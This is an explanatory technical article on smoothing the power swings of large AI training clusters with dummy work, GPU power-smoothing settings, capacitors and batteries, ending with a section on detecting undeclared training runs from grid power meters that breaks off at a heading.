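A small slowdown can cost more than the extra electricity. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Dylan Patel puts power at less than 20% of the cost of a cluster, with most of the rest going on GPUs. If so, 11% more energy adds at most about 2% to the total cost, while a 3% slowdown wastes 3% of the total, including what was spent on the GPUs. A slowdown of that size would add more than a day and a half to a 54-day run like that of Llama 3.

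Oracle considers even a 5% slowdown too expensive for a training run that lasts hundreds of days. Because 5% is the upper bound given for Firefly, the difference between "less than 5%" and "less than 3%" matters commercially. No job-to-job variation is reported for either figure.

Leaving the swings unsmoothed can also reduce performance. According to Oracle, operators often limit the GPUs' maximum power until they are confident that a job's swings are safe. Meta's projections for the GB200 suggest that lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduces a GPU's performance by about 5%. The lower limit would also reduce only the peak of each swing. If the overhead of dummy work is really below 3%, it compares well with limiting power.

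### Crashes and cooperation

Firefly and Oracle's software both run through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which lets two programs use one GPU at the same time. Without it, the GPU would have to keep switching between them. But the programs then share a GPU context, the working environment the chip keeps for a running program. Choukse and colleagues warn that a fault in one program can therefore crash the other.

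This risk grows with the size of the job, because one failed GPU can stop all the others. A job on 83,000 GPUs uses almost 2 million GPU-hours a day. If dummy work caused one crash per million GPU-hours, it would stop the job about twice a day. The real rate could be much lower or higher, and none of the three companies has published one.

When a training job crashes, the dummy work should keep the GPUs busy for a while and then reduce their power gradually. If the dummy work crashes too, the load falls all at once, which is also bad for the grid. Choukse and colleagues would like future systems to separate the two programs so that one can keep running if the other crashes, and they suggest that GPU makers could build the dummy work into the chip's firmware.

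Meta owns the data center, the GPUs and the training job, but in a cloud data center these belong to different parties. The provider has to answer to the utility for the swings, while the customer bears any slowdown and any extra crashes. Large cloud providers usually give customers direct control of the GPUs they rent, so the provider can't install a second program without the customer's help. It may need that help again to adjust the settings when the customer starts training a different model.

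## How do power controls in the GPU smooth the swings?

If the GPU itself limits how its power changes, a cloud provider doesn't need to run a second program beside its customer's training job. Nvidia introduced such a feature, called power smoothing, with the GB200, and Microsoft says it helped develop the feature. Nvidia's *Power and Thermals*, part of a tuning guide for GB200 racks, links power smoothing to failures that large power swings cause in UPS units, transformers and at the utility.

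### The settings

Choukse and colleagues describe four main settings, which an operator stores together in a profile on each GPU.

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Ramp-up rate | How fast the GPU's power may rise |
| Ramp-down rate | How fast its power may fall |
| Power floor | The lowest power the GPU may draw while the setting is active |
| Stop delay | How long the GPU stays at the floor without any work before its power starts to fall |

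The GPU's power controller applies these settings using hardware counters, so it can turn the power floor on and off with very little delay. Switching quickly was the hardest part for software that runs dummy work. Choukse and colleagues expect the controller to be fast enough to meet utilities' limits on individual frequencies, but they don't give the delay in milliseconds.

Nvidia's documentation for nvidia-smi, its command-line tool for managing GPUs, defines the floor as a percentage of a module's maximum power. A module contains the GPU, any Nvidia processor paired with it, and other components. The tool lists ramp rates in milliwatts per second, but *Power Smoothing Information*, Nvidia's guide to the programming interface for the same feature, uses watts per second. An operator who confused the two units would set a ramp a thousand times too fast or too slow.

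### One job from start to finish

A job on 83,000 GB200 GPUs, the size of Meta's cluster, can draw about 100 MW at a TDP of 1,200 W per GPU. Suppose an idle GPU draws 200 W and the utility allows the load to change by 10 MW per second. The operator divides that limit by the number of GPUs and sets both ramp rates to 120 W per second.

Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains how the GB300, the GB200's successor, manages power at the start and end of a job. When the job starts, the power controller caps each GPU's power and then gradually raises the cap. Raising it from 200 W to 1,200 W at 120 W per second takes a little over 8 seconds. The GPUs compute more slowly while the cap is rising, but they all have the same cap, so none should hold up the others.

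During training, power dips in every iteration. With a floor at 90% of TDP, a GPU that would have dropped to 600 W during the all-reduce draws 1,080 W instead. The extra 480 W turns into heat without doing useful work. When computation resumes, power returns to 1,200 W at once, because the ramp rates don't limit changes between the floor and the maximum.

If the job stops for longer, to write a checkpoint or because it has crashed, hardware that Nvidia calls a power burner holds consumption steady while the GPU waits. The burner disengages instantly if work resumes. With a stop delay of 60 seconds, the GPU would stay at or above its floor throughout a 40-second checkpoint. If no work arrives before the delay ends, the burner lowers the GPU's power at the ramp-down rate, and the fall from 1,080 W to 200 W takes about 7 seconds.

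If the stop delay is too short, an ordinary pause triggers the ramp-down, and the job then loses time climbing back to full power. A longer delay wastes more energy. Holding all 83,000 GPUs at the floor uses about 1.5 megawatt-hours per minute. With a one-minute delay and nine stops a day, roughly the rate of interruptions in Llama 3's training, the total would be 13 megawatt-hours a day, or about half a percent of the job's energy. A larger job would probably stop more often, but the delay would still waste much less energy than the floor does during normal training.

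### Who controls the settings

Choukse and colleagues write that a customer's developers can program the feature "in-band", through software on the server itself, and that the cloud provider can program it "out-of-band", through a separate management connection. Nvidia supports in-band control through nvidia-smi and out-of-band control through Redfish, a standard protocol for managing servers remotely.

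The software route requires administrator rights. A user with sufficient permission can also set overrides, which replace the values in the active profile. A provider that kept this permission for itself could hold every GPU to the utility's limits, whichever profile the customer chose. The provider would not need to adapt a dummy-work program to each new training job, although a change in the job might still require a different floor.

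### Tests at 65% and 90% of TDP

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200s with a synthetic load that switched between high and low power as a square wave. They set the floor at 65% of TDP. Their trace shows the gradual rise, the steady phase with the floor active, the stop delay and the gradual fall, so the four settings work together on real hardware. The floor does not prevent short peaks above TDP, which still appear in the trace.

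They acknowledge that a square wave doesn't represent the power pattern of real training, so they used Microsoft's power simulator, StratoSim, to apply a floor of 90% of TDP to their production trace. This produced the 10.5% rise in energy use mentioned earlier.

However, that trace came from H100s, an older chip, and Nvidia offers power smoothing only on its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, and on newer GPUs. The simulation therefore estimates how the floor would affect an H100 job's pattern of dips. A GB200 finishes its computations faster, so unless its network speeds up equally, it will spend a larger share of each iteration communicating, and the floor will use more extra energy. Choukse and colleagues rate both power smoothing and dummy-work software medium for training performance, and rate power smoothing higher only for reliability at scale. They don't report a measured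 slowdown from power smoothing.

### The energy cost of a floor

A floor below full power fills each dip only partly, so it costs less than the complete filling calculated earlier for dummy work. Let $h$ be the share of time at full power, $L$ the power during a dip and $F$ the floor, both as fractions of TDP. Average power without the floor is $h + (1-h)L$. With a floor above $L$, it becomes $h + (1-h)F$, so energy use rises by

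$$\frac{(1-h)(F-L)}{h+(1-h)L}$$

A GPU that spends 75% of its time at full power and the rest at 50% averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5% of TDP. A 90% floor raises this to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 97.5%. Energy use rises by 0.10 / 0.875, or 11.4%. The next table repeats the calculation for other floors, leaving out the brief peaks above TDP.

| Floor | Extra energy | Remaining swing | Share of original swing removed |
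|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of TDP | 4.3% | 35% of TDP | 30% |
| 80% of TDP | 8.6% | 20% of TDP | 60% |
| 90% of TDP | 11.4% | 10% of TDP | 80% |
| 100% of TDP (dummy work only) | 14.3% | None | 100% |

Each ten-point increase in the floor raises energy use by another 2.9% and removes another fifth of the original swing. An operator who needs to reduce the swing only modestly can therefore save energy by choosing a lower floor.

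A lower floor can reduce performance, though, if the utility limits the range between the highest and lowest power. Suppose a job's power may vary by no more than 20% of TDP. With a floor of 65%, its GPUs could draw no more than 85% and would compute more slowly, whereas a floor of 80% would let them use their full TDP. More generally, Choukse and colleagues say that a high floor uses the most energy but lets the job meet a limit on range with the least loss of performance.

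### Why 20% of the range remains

The GB200's power floor can be set no higher than 90% of TDP, and its limit on short peaks no lower than 110%. Each GPU's power can therefore still vary by 20% of TDP. Choukse and colleagues consider a 100 MW job where the utility allows power to vary by 10 MW. The job's power could move between 90 and 110 MW, so GPU power smoothing can't meet the limit by itself. For such cases, they suggest adding software that runs dummy work, such as Firefly.

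The example assumes that the peaks reach the utility's meter and that the GPUs account for the full 100 MW. Rack power supplies normally keep the peaks from reaching the meter, which would leave a range of exactly 10 MW and no margin for error. If GPUs accounted for only 70 of the 100 MW, the range would be 14 MW with the peaks and 7 MW without them.

A 100 MW facility might therefore pass after all, but with the peaks hidden and the same 70% share, a 10 MW range limit would rule out a single job in any facility above about 140 MW. Southern Company's 10 MW cap on individual frequencies is looser and would allow a facility of about 220 MW if the GPUs spent equal time at high and low power.

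Lowering the GPUs' maximum power might narrow the range further. Ardestani and colleagues limited Meta's GB200s to 1,020 W, which is 85% of TDP. If the floor is a percentage of TDP, an operator could set it at 85% too, leaving no gap between the floor and the limit. But according to Nvidia's documentation, the floor is calculated from the module's power ceiling. If lowering the limit also lowers that ceiling, the 10% gap remains.

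### The lifetime counter

Power smoothing gradually wears out the circuitry that drives it. Each GPU has a counter that tracks this wear, and nvidia-smi displays the percentage of the hardware's lifetime remaining. According to Choukse and colleagues, the rate of wear depends on how often the feature is active and how much extra energy it uses. A high power floor on a job with frequent, deep dips would therefore use up the lifetime fastest.

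Sources disagree about that lifetime. Choukse and colleagues consider it reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years of service, but add that real training jobs will give a better picture. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on usage, and concludes that the feature is "not a practical long-term answer". For the feature to last five years, the counter must fall by no more than 1.7 percentage points a month on average, whereas Oracle's estimate implies 4 to 8 points.

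The two estimates may assume different usage. A cluster that trains large models continuously would wear the circuitry faster than one that does so occasionally. Both sources also have an interest in the answer. Several of Choukse's co-authors work for Nvidia, and Oracle was presenting its own software as an alternative. Counter readings from a working cluster would settle the question, but neither source gives any.

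Meta's engineers smoothed the power draw of a GB200 cluster with dummy work, although the chips have the built-in smoothing feature. This is consistent with Oracle's view but doesn't confirm it, because the two main strategies the engineers considered were both software, and they don't cite the hardware's lifetime as a reason for their choice.

### Newer Nvidia chips

Nvidia's current documentation also describes a way to use less of that lifetime. Besides the primary floor, an operator can set a secondary floor that applies while the GPU is actively working. The controller tracks the GPU's average power over a moving window and switches to the primary floor when the average falls close to the secondary one. The secondary floor can be low, so the GPU burns little extra power during the short dips in each iteration. This would suit racks such as the GB300's, whose power supplies contain capacitors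 to cover short dips.

The window has to be longer than an ordinary dip, or the controller would switch floors in every iteration. But a long window delays the response when the job really stops. Suppose a GPU averages 1,050 W, its secondary floor is 400 W, and the controller switches when the average falls below 600 W. With a two-second window, the GPU would spend about 1.4 seconds at 400 W before the primary floor took effect.

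The controller can also set the primary floor from the GPU's recent average power instead of a fixed percentage. After a stop, the GPU would then keep drawing about as much power as the job had been using, which avoids a step up or down to a preset level.

The 90% maximum may not apply to later chips. Nvidia's software reads the highest and lowest permitted floor from each GPU, so a new model could allow a different range without a change to the interface. The documentation gives no values for particular models. System administrators can change the setting that controls the short peaks, but not through nvidia-smi or the programming interface.

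### Google and AMD

Google smooths the power draw of its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), through its compiler, which translates a model's program into instructions for the chip. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports swings of tens of megawatts in Google's clusters, repeating as often as every few seconds for weeks or months. The compiler looks for features of the program associated with these swings, such as the flags that synchronize the chips, and balances the work of the chip's main computing blocks around those points.

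In Google's test on a realistic workload, this cut the power fluctuations by nearly 50%. Average power rose slightly, and performance fell by less than 1%. Temperature swings at the hottest point of a chip also fell, from about 20 °C to 10 °C. This also helps the hardware, because repeated heating and cooling can warp components and degrade the material that carries heat away from the chip.

Google's 50% cut is smaller than the 80% calculated above for a GB200 with a 90% floor, but Google measured it on a running system. The result comes from only one test, and Google's method covers less of a job than Nvidia's feature does. In February 2025, Gan and Ranganathan described gradual power changes at the start and end of a job as something Google might add later.

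AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in data center GPUs, has not announced an equivalent in its main technical documents. AMD's 2026 white paper on the MI455X GPU and the 72-GPU Helios rack mentions power management only in general terms and describes no power floor or ramp rate. AMD's (2025) release notes for the earlier MI355X list five firmware enhancements, none for power smoothing. This is weak evidence that AMD lacks such a control, because it could offer one to large customers without advertising it. Without one, operators of AMD GPUs would have to rely on dummy work or on energy storage outside the chip.

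## How do capacitors and batteries smooth the swings?

Dummy work and power floors fill the dips in a training job's power by turning electricity into heat. A capacitor or battery can instead store that electricity and return it a moment later. It charges while the GPUs exchange data and discharges while they compute, so the grid can supply the job's average power throughout. Because the average is below the peak, storage also lowers the site's maximum power draw.

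### How much storage a swing needs

Suppose a GPU's power alternates between two levels that differ by $\Delta P$, and it spends a share $r$ of each period $T$ at the higher level. Its average power is then $r\,\Delta P$ above the lower level. To hold the supply at that average, the storage must absorb $r\,\Delta P$ for the whole low phase, which lasts $(1-r)T$. The energy it takes in is

$$E = r(1-r)\,\Delta P\,T$$

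In the high phase, the storage device supplies $(1-r)\,\Delta P$ for a time $rT$. This returns the energy it absorbed in the low phase, so it ends each iteration with the same stored energy it started with.

If a GB200 draws 1,200 W for 70% of a one-second iteration and 500 W for the rest, storage can flatten the 700 W swing so that the grid supplies a steady 990 W, 210 W less than the old peak. Storage supplies that 210 W during the 0.7 seconds of high draw, which takes 147 joules (J). Dummy work would instead hold the GPU at 1,200 W and burn an extra 210 J in every iteration. Storage wastes only the energy it loses in charging and discharging, which is about 9 J per iteration at the 97% efficiency each way that *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (Ko, Zhu and Shim, 2026) assumes for its devices.

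Storage that holds less than $E$ still reduces the swing. If it spreads its charging and discharging evenly over the two phases, it removes a share of the swing equal to its capacity divided by $E$. Because $E$ grows with the period, the same device removes a smaller share of slower swings.

### NVIDIA's capacitors

The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks contain electrolytic capacitors that store 65 J per GPU. The capacitors fill about half of each supply's volume, according to NVIDIA, which designed the unit with LITEON. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack stores 400 J per GPU. The table shows how well each would smooth a 700 W swing if power were high 70% of the time.

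| Period | Storage needed per GPU | Share removed by 65 J | Share removed by 400 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 59 J | 100% | 100% |
| 1 s | 147 J | 44% | 100% |
| 2.5 s (the 0.4 Hz swing in Virginia) | 368 J | 18% | 100% |
| 5.9 s (estimate for Llama 3 405B) | 867 J | 7% | 46% |
| 22 s | 3,234 J | 2% | 12% |

The last row matters because of Choukse and colleagues' H100 production trace. *EasyRider*, a paper by Stanford University engineers, found that the trace's largest dips come about 22 seconds apart, in addition to the faster swings. Ko and colleagues likewise put its dominant fluctuation near 0.05 Hz, or once every 20 seconds. Short dips need less energy than the table suggests, but a capacitor in a power supply would still run out partway through a long one. *EasyRider* lists the GB300's capacitors as covering events of up to 60 milliseconds, which is roughly how long 65 J alone could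 make up for a drop of 1,080 W.

NVIDIA tested the new supply on a GB200 rack training a Megatron language model, measuring the alternating current going into one power shelf and the direct current coming out. With the old supplies, the input rose and fell with the rack's consumption. When the same rack ran the same workload with the new ones, most of that variation disappeared from the input and the peak was 30% lower. The output still showed the same pattern of spikes, according to the chart description in the post's Chinese edition, NVIDIA's *新的 GB300 NVL72 功能如何为 AI 提供稳定的动力*. The GPUs' power use was swinging as before, but the capacitors kept the swings from passing upstream.

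NVIDIA measured this on real hardware running a real training job, which has been done for few other smoothing methods, but it gives neither the iteration length nor a frequency spectrum. For a 700 W swing with equal time at high and low power, 65 J is enough only if the period is below about 0.4 seconds, so the job probably had short iterations or its highest peaks were brief. A job with five-second iterations is unlikely to get the same 30%.

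For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA reports a reduction of up to 25% in peak current and writes that the design "eliminates the need for massive battery packs" against large power transients. The claim about batteries is hard to accept in general. A Vera Rubin rack draws far more power than its predecessors, so each GPU's swing is probably larger too. If the swing is 1,400 W, 400 J of storage would flatten only swings with periods up to about 1.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* describes site batteries as essential for large AI campuses, partly to absorb the swings that remain after smoothing in the GPU and the rack.

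### EasyRider: a battery in the rack

The Stanford engineers published their own design in April 2026. It sits between a rack and the direct-current supply for the row. A filter of capacitors and inductors removes the fastest fluctuations, a converter keeps the rack's voltage constant, and a battery handles the slower fluctuations. The battery's control circuit reacts without software.

The circuit measures the gap between the power the rack is using and the power coming from the grid, and closes it at a rate proportional to its size. In the prototype, the constant of proportionality, $\beta$, was 0.1 per second. If the rack suddenly drops from full power to zero, the battery absorbs the excess while the grid's supply falls, at first by 10% of the rated power per second and then more slowly as the gap shrinks. After 30 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 95%.

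The same rule flattens repeated swings. For a swing at frequency $f$ well above $\beta/2\pi$, the share that reaches the grid is about

$$\frac{\beta}{2\pi f}$$

which is 1.6% at 1 Hz and 8% at 0.2 Hz. A 98% cut at 1 Hz would bring all four of the sites considered earlier under Southern Company's 10 MW cap. At 0.2 Hz, the two 1.5 GW sites would still exceed it. Their operators would need a smaller $\beta$ and more storage, because the energy needed to ride through a complete stop is the size of the drop divided by $\beta$.

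For a 700 W drop, that energy is 7,000 J per GPU, 48 times as much as flattening the one-second swing takes. If the operator uses only the middle fifth of the battery's charge range to prolong its life, the battery must hold 35,000 J. A battery can easily hold that much, which is about 10 watt-hours, less than many phones store. Capacitors like those in the GB300 supply would have to be more than 100 times as large to hold even 7,000 J.

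The prototype delivers up to 10 kW at 400 volts, so it could power only a small part of a modern rack. The engineers tested it with a scaled version of the H100 production trace and with power profiles from training a 125-million-parameter language model on a retired server with two Titan X GPUs. The prototype kept the ramp rate below 10% of rated power per second and all fluctuations faster than 2 Hz below their chosen limit. In a calculation for a 40 MW cluster, based on a measured H100 job, the load fell at 194 MW per second when the job hit a fault. The design would smooth that drop too, because the circuit responds to changes in current whatever their cause.

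In one comparison on the Titan X server, the prototype used 19% less energy than dummy work. This figure isn't a good estimate for large jobs, because much of the difference came from the dummy-work run's warm-up, which lasted about 41 seconds in a short test and would be negligible in a run of several weeks. The two GPUs also had no network dips to fill, only pauses for checkpoints. If dummy work adds 11% to a large job's energy use, as the estimates in an earlier section suggest, replacing it with storage could cut the total by at most about 10%, before subtracting the storage's own losses.

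The parts for the prototype cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, storage for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's cost, which the engineers estimate at $3.7 million. The storage estimate excludes assembly and floor space, and the team didn't try to make the prototype compact.

### Batteries for the whole site

xAI took a different route at its Colossus cluster in Memphis, where it put large batteries beside the building. Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to a working group of the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, lists the cluster at 200,000 GPUs and about 250 MW, with load smoothing as one of two uses for its Megapack batteries. It quotes Elon Musk, who runs both companies, describing "10-20 MW shifts several times per second" at the site in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs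 backed by Tesla batteries* puts the installation at 150 MW and mentions only backup and periods of high demand. xAI has also been receiving Megapacks for its second Memphis facility, an order worth $375 million according to Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025).

Site batteries are sized by power, so they store far more energy than each swing moves. If a data center's load swings by 100 MW once a second and spends 70% of the time at high power, the batteries must charge at 70 MW when the load is low. That takes 35 Megapacks at 2 MW each. Together they hold 140 MWh, while each swing moves only 5.8 kWh in and out.

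The harder problem is timing. If a battery measures the load and copies its changes with a delay $\tau$, the fraction of the swing left over is

$$2\,\left|\sin(\pi f \tau)\right|$$

If a battery responds 50 milliseconds late, 31% of a 1 Hz swing remains. A 10 Hz swing doubles, because the battery discharges when it should be charging. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls controlling site batteries to smooth these swings an open challenge.

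Tesla therefore combines measurement with grid-forming control, in which the battery's inverter holds its own voltage steady. When the load jumps, current flows at once from both the battery and the grid, without waiting for a measurement, and splits according to how easily each path conducts. Tesla claims that this removes more than 70% of the variation and that it has tested smoothing on AI training loads beyond 25 MW. Charts from those tests compare a generator's behavior with the batteries off and on, but the presentation gives no percentage for them. A 70% cut falls short of the 79–97% that the earlier sites would need under Southern Company's cap, so this kind of battery would have to be combined with smoothing in the racks or the GPUs. Because the grid and the battery share each jump, the battery should supply a smaller part of it where the grid connection is strong.

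Several research groups propose pairing the battery with a supercapacitor, which stores more energy than an ordinary capacitor and responds faster than a battery. Ko and colleagues simulated a load that varied by 50 MW, using a 30 MW battery for changes slower than about 0.2 Hz and a 10 MW supercapacitor for faster ones. Together they kept the power drawn from the grid nearly constant. When the load rose steeply at startup, the supercapacitor reached its power limit and grid frequency dipped briefly. A larger supercapacitor helped, but the benefit leveled off beyond 15 MW while the cost kept rising.

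*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulated a similar pair on the 140-bus northeastern grid model that Ko and Zhu used. The frequency swing at the worst-affected generator fell from 0.0151 to 0.0013 Hz. However, the controller plans over a short window of future load, which the simulation supplies exactly. A real site would have to predict that load, and a fault or a late GPU would make the prediction wrong. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes a controller that needs no forecast and concentrates on the grid's natural frequencies.

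The usual objection to site batteries is their cost. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, citing the investment bank Lazard, give $38–80 million for 100 MW of two-hour storage, and close to $1 billion for a battery sized for a gigawatt site. The operator would still have to buy UPS units and diesel generators. But smoothing doesn't require a battery as powerful as the site. If a 1 GW site swung by 375 MW, with equal time at high and low power, 188 MW of storage would be enough, at a cost of $71–150 million. The data center developer Crusoe estimates that dummy work at a 1 GW site wastes 672 gigawatt-hours a year, including the extra cooling. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs $40 million a year, so the smaller battery could pay for itself in two to four years if it smooths well enough to replace the dummy work.

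### Where to put the storage

Choukse and colleagues weighed four positions for storage (the server, the rack, the row and the whole data center) and preferred the rack. Sharing one large battery saves nothing in synchronous training, because the usual argument for it depends on users peaking at different times, and here they all peak together. A battery at the site's edge also leaves every transformer, UPS and cable inside the building exposed to the full swing. If one rack's storage fails, the other racks continue to smooth their own loads. *EasyRider* adds that an operator can buy rack storage as racks arrive, while a site battery has to match the expected peak from the start.

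Mughees and colleagues point out that rack storage puts more electronics in each rack, which adds new ways to fail, and that its total cost rises with every rack installed. Capacitors also can't smooth swings that last minutes. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, that sites need storage at several levels, working together.

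| Position | How long it can supply power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in the rack | Milliseconds to seconds | Too little energy for slow swings |
| Batteries in the rack | Minutes | More parts in each rack that can fail |
| UPS batteries | Minutes | Wear from constant cycling |
| Site batteries | Hours | Equipment inside the building still sees the swings |

A change in how data centers distribute power may make the choice easier. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a design that converts the utility's alternating current to direct current, at 800 volts, near where it enters the building instead of in each rack. Batteries and capacitors work on direct current, so an operator could attach them at many points along the path to the racks. NVIDIA places capacitors close to the racks for fast swings and large batteries at the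 utility connection for slower ones.

The supplier DIMAAG proposes putting the battery directly on the 800-volt line. A battery there would shield the rectifier and everything on the grid side of it from the swings. Wright (2026) presented this design to ERCOT in *A new 800VDC Power Architecture* as a way to satisfy a proposed Texas rule that would bar a load from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within any 5 seconds. Wright's slides show the layout but no test results.

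### Battery wear

Estimates of how long a smoothing battery lasts range from weeks to 60 years. The low figure is based on the early replacements that Uptime Institute and others reported. *EasyRider* projects the high figure using a computer model of aging in lithium iron phosphate cells. The model predicts that the battery's capacity would take about 60 years to fall to 80% with the H100 trace, and about ten years with deeper and more frequent swings.

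Most of the gap probably comes from the battery's size relative to the energy passing through it. *EasyRider*'s battery is big because it has to deliver high power, and the swings use less than 1% of its capacity. Shallow cycles around half charge do little damage. Tesla puts the life of a five-minute UPS battery that smooths AI loads at about one year, and that of a two-hour Megapack at 20 years. Tesla sells the Megapack, but the ratio is plausible. At the same power rating, a two-hour battery holds 24 times as much energy as a five-minute one, so each cell absorbs and releases about 1/24 as much energy during the same swings.

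The 60-year figure is uncertain because cells also age with time and heat, and nobody has run this design for even a few years. NVIDIA acknowledges that few site batteries have been used this way long enough to set benchmarks.

A smoothing battery also has to stay partly charged so it can both absorb and release power. Small losses and measurement errors make its charge drift away from the middle. In the *EasyRider* prototype, the charge drifted to 62% within a few hours, and a slow software loop brought it back to 50% in about 20 minutes. The operator of a site battery may also want it full in case of an outage, or may have promised to discharge it when the grid is short of power. Either would leave too little room for smoothing.

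### Why combine storage with GPU controls

Choukse and colleagues rate rack storage as the least wasteful of energy but the most expensive of the three approaches. They rate it equal to dummy-work software, and better than the GPU's own power smoothing, at meeting the strictest limits. They tested it only in simulation, using their production trace. In the paper and a Microsoft blog post, they recommend using storage to handle the swings during steady training and the GPUs to handle starts, stops and emergencies.

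Calculations for the job on 83,000 GB200s, where each GPU's share of the utility's ramp limit was 120 W per second, support this split. If the job stops and every GPU drops from 1,200 to 200 W, storage would have to absorb about 4,200 J per GPU to stretch the fall over 8 seconds. That is 64 times the capacity of the GB300's capacitors, and such stops might happen nine times a day. The GPUs' power burners can produce the same gradual fall by wasting 96 kilowatt-hours across the whole cluster per stop, about $6 worth of electricity. Storage is the better choice for the swings within each iteration, because filling the 700 W dips of the earlier example with dummy work would burn 418 megawatt-hours a day on the same cluster, about $25,000 worth.

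The capacitors and GPUs have to share information. If the capacitors are nearly full when a dip begins, the GPUs must raise their power floor before the storage runs out of room. Choukse and colleagues asked in 2025 for racks and GPUs that could exchange the state of charge, and Vera Rubin's GPUs now monitor it continuously. For still larger jobs, Choukse's team would add site batteries and a monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies and cuts power to part of the load if milder steps fail.

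Microsoft appears to use a version of this combination. Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta* describes supplementary workloads, GPU-based power controls and on-site storage at one facility. The article repeats the claim that the software and GPU controls stabilize power "without waste", which can't be literally true because the supplementary workloads exist to use electricity. It also includes no measurement of the power the site draws from the grid.

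## Can a power meter show that a facility is training a model?

An unsmoothed training run makes a facility's power draw rise and fall at regular intervals, and a meter at the grid connection point can record that pattern without the operator's help. This interests people who want governments to limit or register large training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a US precedent, an executive order that required developers to self-report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations from October 2023 to January 2025.

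Rival states would probably want stronger assurance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it can't trust others to do the same. The question became more pressing in 2026. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. In September, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

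A United Nations brief (2025) gives two technical reasons to focus such checks on computing hardware, which are that advanced AI requires it and that its large-scale use is detectable. But most chips that serve models to users can also train them, so an operator may admit to owning the chips but insist that they only run inference. The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an AI safety research organization, lists three ways to check that claim. The operator could log the chips' activity for later audit, inspectors could re-run some of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, or inspectors could classify the work from power draw and other external measurements.

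### Where metering fits

Baker and colleagues describe six methods that states could combine.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records what it has run | The verifier may not trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, including power meters | Devices measure the chips from outside | Measurements are imprecise |
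| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | A violator may need only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Third parties can't easily check it |

A power meter is easy to add to an existing building, and its readings don't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. It can't show whether the operator's declared work is genuine, so Baker and colleagues would pair it with re-running samples of that work.

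Earlier proposals mostly concerned total energy. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested estimating a site's computation from its energy use, but warned that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computation a machine has done, because the energy per operation varies.

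Changes in power over time were not obviously more useful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought that electricity data could help reveal undisclosed data centers, but that even detailed readings from equipment inside a data center couldn't yet reliably show what kind of work it was doing. The 2026 studies give reason to revise the second view, at least for synchronous training.

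### A choice between two explanations

Kimpson and colleagues treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses: either the facility is running what its operator declared, which is mostly inference, or a training run has replaced that inference. In both cases, the main workload accounts for 90% of the peak AI power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Those eight jobs produce faint spectral lines even in a compliant facility, so the detector must find a strong line among them.

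The training power comes from Ko and Zhu's load model, with cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz and an added slow drift. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so the researchers wrote one with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz that slowly strengthen and weaken, plus short bursts of power for incoming prompts, which arrive at random about every 12 seconds. They made this load deliberately noisy, with more total fluctuation than training in the range of frequencies they search, 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, but not concentrated at one frequency.

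Their standard meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes, with a random error of about 0.5% of the average reading. They assume that nothing between the GPUs and the meter changes the shape of the load. The detector scores each five-minute trace and declares training if the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of traces from the simulated compliant facility would trigger false alarms.

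### Why a search at one frequency fails

The simplest detector would calculate one spectrum for the whole trace and look for a tall peak. This works well if the cadence stays constant, but in a real job, slow hardware can lengthen every iteration for minutes or hours, which slows the cadence.

Suppose the oscillation's frequency rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.0 Hz over five minutes. A spectrum of those five minutes separates frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, so the oscillation's power spreads across about 30 frequency bins, each with about a thirtieth of the total. The spectrum no longer has a tall peak, even though the GPUs' power draw swings as strongly as before.

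Kimpson and colleagues tried two detectors of this kind. The first averages the spectra of overlapping 51-second segments and looks for the highest peak. Averaging short segments blurs a moving line less than taking a single long spectrum does. This detector detected 98% of training runs when the cadence didn't drift, but only 59% when the drift had a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz. The second looks for a wave that stays perfectly regular throughout the trace. It never detected more than 3% of the runs, even without drift, because the model's random variation in iteration length blurs the line too much.

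### How the tracker follows the line

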